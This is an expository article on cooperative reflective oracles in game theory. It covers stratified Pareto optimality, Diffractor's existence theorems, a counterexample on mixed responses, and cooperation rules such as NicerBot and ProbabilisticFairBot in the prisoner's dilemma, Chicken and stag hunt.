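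A change from one reflective oracle to another is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for a player if it meets three conditions:

1. The player is better off.
2. No one on whom the player depends is worse off.
3. Everyone who doesn't depend on the player gets the same utility as before.

An oracle is *stratified Pareto optimal* for a player if no reflective oracle is a stratified Pareto improvement on it for that player. When the prisoners' common probability of cooperation rises from 1/2 to 1, each prisoner's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. This is an improvement for both prisoners, and the jailer's loss doesn't count. The third condition prevents a change that helps players in one game from harming players in an unrelated game that uses the same oracle.

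*Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* gave the original definition, whose third condition requires players who don't depend on the improved player to keep the same strategies. Diffractor requires only that their utilities stay the same.

Diffractor's definition was meant to make more changes count as improvements. A commenter argued that it fails to do this, because the second and third conditions together mean that nobody can be worse off, which is the ordinary definition. Diffractor replied that some additional changes do count. That is true of the definition given here, which follows the explanation in words, because neither condition applies to players like the jailer. The third doesn't apply because the jailer depends on the prisoners, and the second doesn't apply because the prisoners don't depend on the jailer. But the formal version reverses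 the order of dependence. Taken literally, it would require the jailer's utility to stay the same, and the prisoners' move to full cooperation would not count.

The dependence rule has other weaknesses. Another commenter noted that a player could bring any utility function into the calculation by asking about a program that has it. If one prisoner's program made a pointless query about the jailer, all three players would depend on each other, and every value of p would again be optimal. A comment on the 2017 post describes a similar problem with a third player who must give one of the prisoners a bonus of 0.0000000001. The prisoners' utilities now depend on that player, so the player's opposition to their cooperation counts in full. Garrabrant agreed that this notion of dependence was too crude and said the group had not found a better one.

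### Infinite chains of players

With infinitely many players, there may be no oracle that is stratified Pareto optimal for everyone. The 2017 post gives an example with one player for each integer. Each player wants to output 1 with the highest possible probability. A player's probability must be half the previous player's if that is above 0, and can take any value if the previous player's is 0.

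In every consistent outcome, either all the probabilities are 0, or there is a first player with a positive probability and each later player's probability is half the previous player's. Someone can always improve on this by starting earlier. If player 5 is the first with a positive probability, player 4 could do better by outputting 1 with certainty, which wouldn't affect the earlier players, on whom player 4 depends. But then player 3 could start instead, and so on forever.

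An oracle is *almost* stratified Pareto optimal for a player if it is stratified Pareto optimal for that player or is a limit of oracles that are. As the starting point in the example moves back without end, any particular player's probability is halved more and more times and approaches 0. The outcome where everyone has probability 0 is therefore almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player, and it is the only outcome that is. It also gives every player the lowest possible utility.

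The commenter who questioned the third condition also questioned this weaker one, which seemed unable to narrow the choice of oracle or guarantee that one existed, because adding limits to a set can only enlarge it and adds nothing to an empty set. Diffractor answered that each player has a separate, nonempty set of optimal oracles. These sets may have no oracle in common, but they share at least one once the limits are added to each set. The 2017 post defends the weaker condition on the grounds that players have only approximate access to what the others do, so an objection to an outcome should still hold if the outcome changes slightly.

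Diffractor's Theorem 1 states that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player, and fully stratified Pareto optimal for players in *well-founded* groups. A group is a set of players who all depend on each other. It is well-founded if it is finite and its members ask only about each other or about players in other well-founded groups. For example, two prisoners who ask only about each other form a well-founded group.

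The proof begins with a finite set of players. It takes a group that doesn't depend on any other group and keeps only the reflective oracles that are Pareto optimal for that group. From these it keeps the ones that are best for a group that depends only on the first, and continues until it has covered every group. The limits of the remaining oracles form a nonempty compact set. Since this works for every finite set of players, a compactness argument extends the result to all players at once. Diffractor gave only this sketch, saying the full proofs were long and offering to post them if anyone was interested. Garrabrant had stopped his own series because a co-author was preparing a formal paper. When someone asked three years later whether the paper existed, he pointed to Diffractor's post.

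### When a mixed response has no matching oracle

Diffractor's Theorem 2 connects Theorem 1, which is about oracles, to the players' rules, which are about strategies. It covers games with finitely many players, each with finitely many possible outputs, who always halt and query the oracle only about one another. If each player's output probabilities also change continuously with all the players' probabilities, every consistent outcome comes from some reflective oracle. By a corollary, every outcome that is Pareto-optimal among these consistent outcomes comes from a cooperative oracle.

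Continuity is a severe requirement because it rules out playing the best response. In Matching Pennies, the first player's best response jumps from tails to heads as the second player's probability of heads passes 1/2. A continuous rule has to replace this jump with a steep slope, with one particular mixture for each probability.

A more natural approach would give a player a set of acceptable responses and let the choice of oracle determine which one the player makes, since a reflective oracle can answer with any probability at an exact threshold. But Kakutani's theorem requires a convex set of responses, and the responses that different oracles produce don't always form one. In a counterexample from January 2018, player A tosses a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the answer is no, B makes move 3. If it is yes, B asks the same question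 again, making move 1 after a second yes and move 2 after a no.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. B makes move 1 with probability x², move 2 with probability x(1 − x), and move 3 with probability 1 − x:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with x = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Oracle with x = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of these two | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
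| Oracle that gives move 1 the same probability as the average | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

No single oracle gives B the average probability for every move. For B to make move 1 with probability 62.5%, the oracle must answer yes about 79% of the time, which gives the wrong probabilities for the other two moves. This happens because B's two calls are independent, so the formula contains x². If one coin toss decided which oracle answered both calls, B would make each move with exactly the average probability. Taylor's oracle distribution allows this shared toss, but an ordinary reflective oracle does not.

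One could also say that B never halts and that the oracle fills in its missing probabilities, which can take any values. The post that gives the counterexample rejects this as unrealistic, because a player in Matching Pennies does show a side of the coin. It concludes that the continuity requirement has to stay until someone finds a better way to interpret a set of responses.

### Chicken and an evening out

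Diffractor proposes a matching rule for the version of Chicken with payoffs of 2 and 3. A player goes straight with the same probability as the opponent, unless the opponent swerves more than 5/6 of the time, in which case the player always goes straight.

Suppose two players use this rule. Neither can swerve more than 5/6 of the time, because the other would respond by always going straight, and the first would then have to do the same. Below that limit, each matches the other's probability of swerving, so both swerve with the same probability p between 0 and 5/6. Each gets 5p − 3p², which rises throughout this range. A cooperative oracle therefore selects p = 5/6, which gives each player 25/12, slightly more than the 2 they get in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The choice of oracle matters greatly, since p = 0 is also consistent and makes them crash every time.

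Theorem 2 doesn't allow the rule's jump at 5/6, but a steep slope above 5/6 would still make this outcome possible. An opponent who always goes straight against this player crashes, so throwing the steering wheel out of the window doesn't help. The player who follows the rule crashes too, and gets 0 when swerving would have given 2.

When a player with the matching rule faces one who uses the best response, two outcomes are consistent. In one, both swerve 2/3 of the time and get 2 each on average. In the other, the player with the matching rule always goes straight and gets 3, while the best responder always swerves and still gets 2. A cooperative oracle selects the second outcome because it is better for one player and no worse for the other.

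In another of Diffractor's examples, one player prefers a movie and the other prefers a board game at home. Both want to spend the evening together, though seeing a movie alone is still worth something. Each player goes to whichever event the other is more likely to choose, except that near 50% their own probability changes steeply but continuously. This has three consistent outcomes: both choose the movie, both choose the board game, or each player chooses between the two events with equal probability.

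Suppose that a player gets 3 for attending the preferred event together, 2 for attending the other together, and 1 for a movie alone. If each chooses at random, they average 1.5. Both do better if they attend either event together, so a cooperative oracle never selects the random outcome. They always meet because they use the same oracle, which fixes one event for both. However, the oracle can't divide the evenings fairly. A coin toss that sent both to the movie half the time would give each an average of 2.5, but only if their random draws agreed.

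These examples assume that someone picks the right oracle. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a way for players to narrow down the outcomes themselves. The method divides all combinations of strategies into small cells, which the players eliminate in rounds by changing their rules. In each round, a random assignment makes each player responsible for keeping some of the eliminated cells out of play, and players can also eliminate the remaining cells they like least. When only one cell is left, its midpoint is Pareto optimal among the cells' midpoints. If another midpoint were at least as good for everyone and better for someone, every player would have ranked that midpoint's cell higher and eliminated the final cell first.

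A commenter found a flaw in this. Suppose the final midpoint gives three players 2, 2 and 3, and another midpoint gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The third player is slightly worse off at the second midpoint, so moving there isn't a Pareto improvement. But a point close to it might give 100, 100 and 3, which would be one. Making the cells smaller isn't guaranteed to fix this. The post's author accepted the objection and proposed a weaker goal, an outcome from which no change could make every player better off by more than a small amount.

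### A slightly less cooperative opponent

The matching rule for the prisoner's dilemma is very sensitive to small differences between the players. Suppose the first player matches the second's probability of cooperation, while the second's probability is 0.001 lower than the first's, or zero if that would be negative. If the first cooperated with probability 0.5, the second would cooperate with probability 0.499. The first would have to match that, which would lower the second's probability to 0.498, and so on until both reached zero. Mutual defection is the only fixed point, so even a cooperative oracle can't produce cooperation. Each player's payoff falls from almost 2 to 1.

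Diffractor accepted this drawback because a player who tolerates a little exploitation gives others a reason to exploit it. Some rules are less sensitive. The players who wanted to cooperate only 90% of the time lower their probability of cooperating by at most 4/7 of any reduction in their opponent's, while the matching player lowers it by the full amount. If one of them faces an opponent whose probability of cooperating is 0.001 lower than its own, it can still cooperate about 76.5% of the time. But this tolerance leaves the player open to exploitation, since it considers it fair to cooperate up to a third of the time with an opponent who always defects.

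Another problem with the matching rule is that it cooperates with players who would cooperate whatever it did, although defecting against them would yield 3 instead of 2. Diffractor wanted a rule that could exploit such players and still cooperate with copies of itself, but didn't have a general method for finding one.

A program called NicerBot does not need a cooperative oracle. With a small probability ε it cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it matches the opponent. If two copies each cooperate with probability p, then p = ε + (1 − ε)p, so p must be 1. Every reflective oracle therefore leads them to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues describe a version by Oesterheld that needs no oracle, because it runs the opponent's program instead of querying an oracle about it. Two such programs simulate each other, but each layer has a chance ε of cooperating without a further simulation, so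 the chain ends. If ε is 0.01, the chain takes 99 simulations on average.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. The objection is correct for the version defined in the post, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than the opponent's. NicerBot then cooperates with certainty even if the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − ε, so the opponent gets 2 + ε. The version above doesn't have this problem if ε is below 1/2, because an opponent who lowers its own probability by d gains d from defecting more often but loses 2(1 − ε)d from NicerBot cooperating less.

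Either version can still be exploited slightly, since it sometimes cooperates with a player who always defects. According to a comment on the second *Cooperative Oracles* post, the project began as an attempt to find an agent that would cooperate with itself under every reflective oracle and could not be exploited at all. No rule that depends only on the opponent's probability of cooperating can do both. An unexploitable rule of this kind must always defect against an opponent who always defects, so mutual defection is a fixed point for two copies of it, and avoiding that outcome requires some way to select among fixed points.

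*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* tries to build the selection into the programs. Each player gets one random prediction of what the opponent will do, what the opponent predicts about the player, and so on. The player's program must also specify what to do if this chain of predictions is empty, although that has probability zero in actual play. A program called ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if the chain is empty and otherwise copies the first predicted move. When two of these programs play each other, their moves are calculated by starting from an empty chain, which gives cooperation. Each later move copies the one before it, so the result is full cooperation. The program also never cooperates more often than its opponent. But a commenter noted that another program could behave like this one whenever the chain is finite and defect when it is infinite.

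### Payoffs that independent players cannot reach

A cooperative oracle is still a reflective oracle with independent calls. It can select better probabilities for the players, but their actions remain independent given what they observe. In Chicken, for example, no cooperative oracle can give both players the expected payoff of 2.5 that a shared coin would.

*Reflective oracles and superationality* points out that this limit makes no difference in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A player's average payoff is 1 + 2q − p, which depends only on each player's probability of cooperating, not on how often particular combinations of actions occur. Independent players can therefore achieve every average payoff that correlated players can.

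This is no longer true if the reward for defecting alone is much larger. Suppose it is 10 instead of 3. Two players who match each other's probability p then get

2p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 7p².

The highest value is 23/7, or about 3.29, when p is 4/7, and a cooperative oracle would select it. The players would average 5 if they used a shared coin to decide which one of them defects each time. A correlated equilibrium can't achieve this, because the player whose turn it is to cooperate would do better by defecting. To average 5, the players need both a shared draw and a rule other than the best response.

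The same post describes agents that combine the two. The first agent uses the oracle to estimate both players' probabilities and looks for a small change that would help them both. If it finds one, it usually plays as the oracle predicts but occasionally takes an action that moves towards the improvement. A situation where such a change exists can't be a fixed point, because the agent would depart from its own predicted behaviour.

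This agent can get stuck when only a large change in strategy would improve its payoff. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes for a hare always gets 3, while hunters who go for the stag get 4 each if both do so and nothing if only one does. If both go for the stag with probability s, each averages 4s² + 3(1 − s). As s rises from zero, this average falls until s reaches 3/8, so two agents that consider only small changes may keep hunting hares. The agent can also cooperate with an opponent who always defects, unless it has a rule against accepting less than it could guarantee itself.

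Without a shared source of randomness, these agents can reach only the best outcomes open to independent players. The post therefore adds a random process that both agents can observe. The oracle gives each agent the joint probabilities of both players' actions and the process's result. The agents can then shift towards one pair of actions on some results and towards another pair on others. In the modified dilemma, for example, one player could defect on half of the results and the other player on the rest. With this change, every fixed point is Pareto optimal among all joint distributions, including correlated ones.

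Cooper and colleagues found a similar division for programs that simulate each other without an oracle. If the programs share a random sequence, they can reach any feasible payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Without a shared sequence, they can't reach even all of these payoffs that independent strategies can produce. Programs that compare source code, such as CliqueBot, can. But Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 theorem about such programs covers only payoffs that independent strategies can produce, so reading the other player's code doesn't replace shared randomness.
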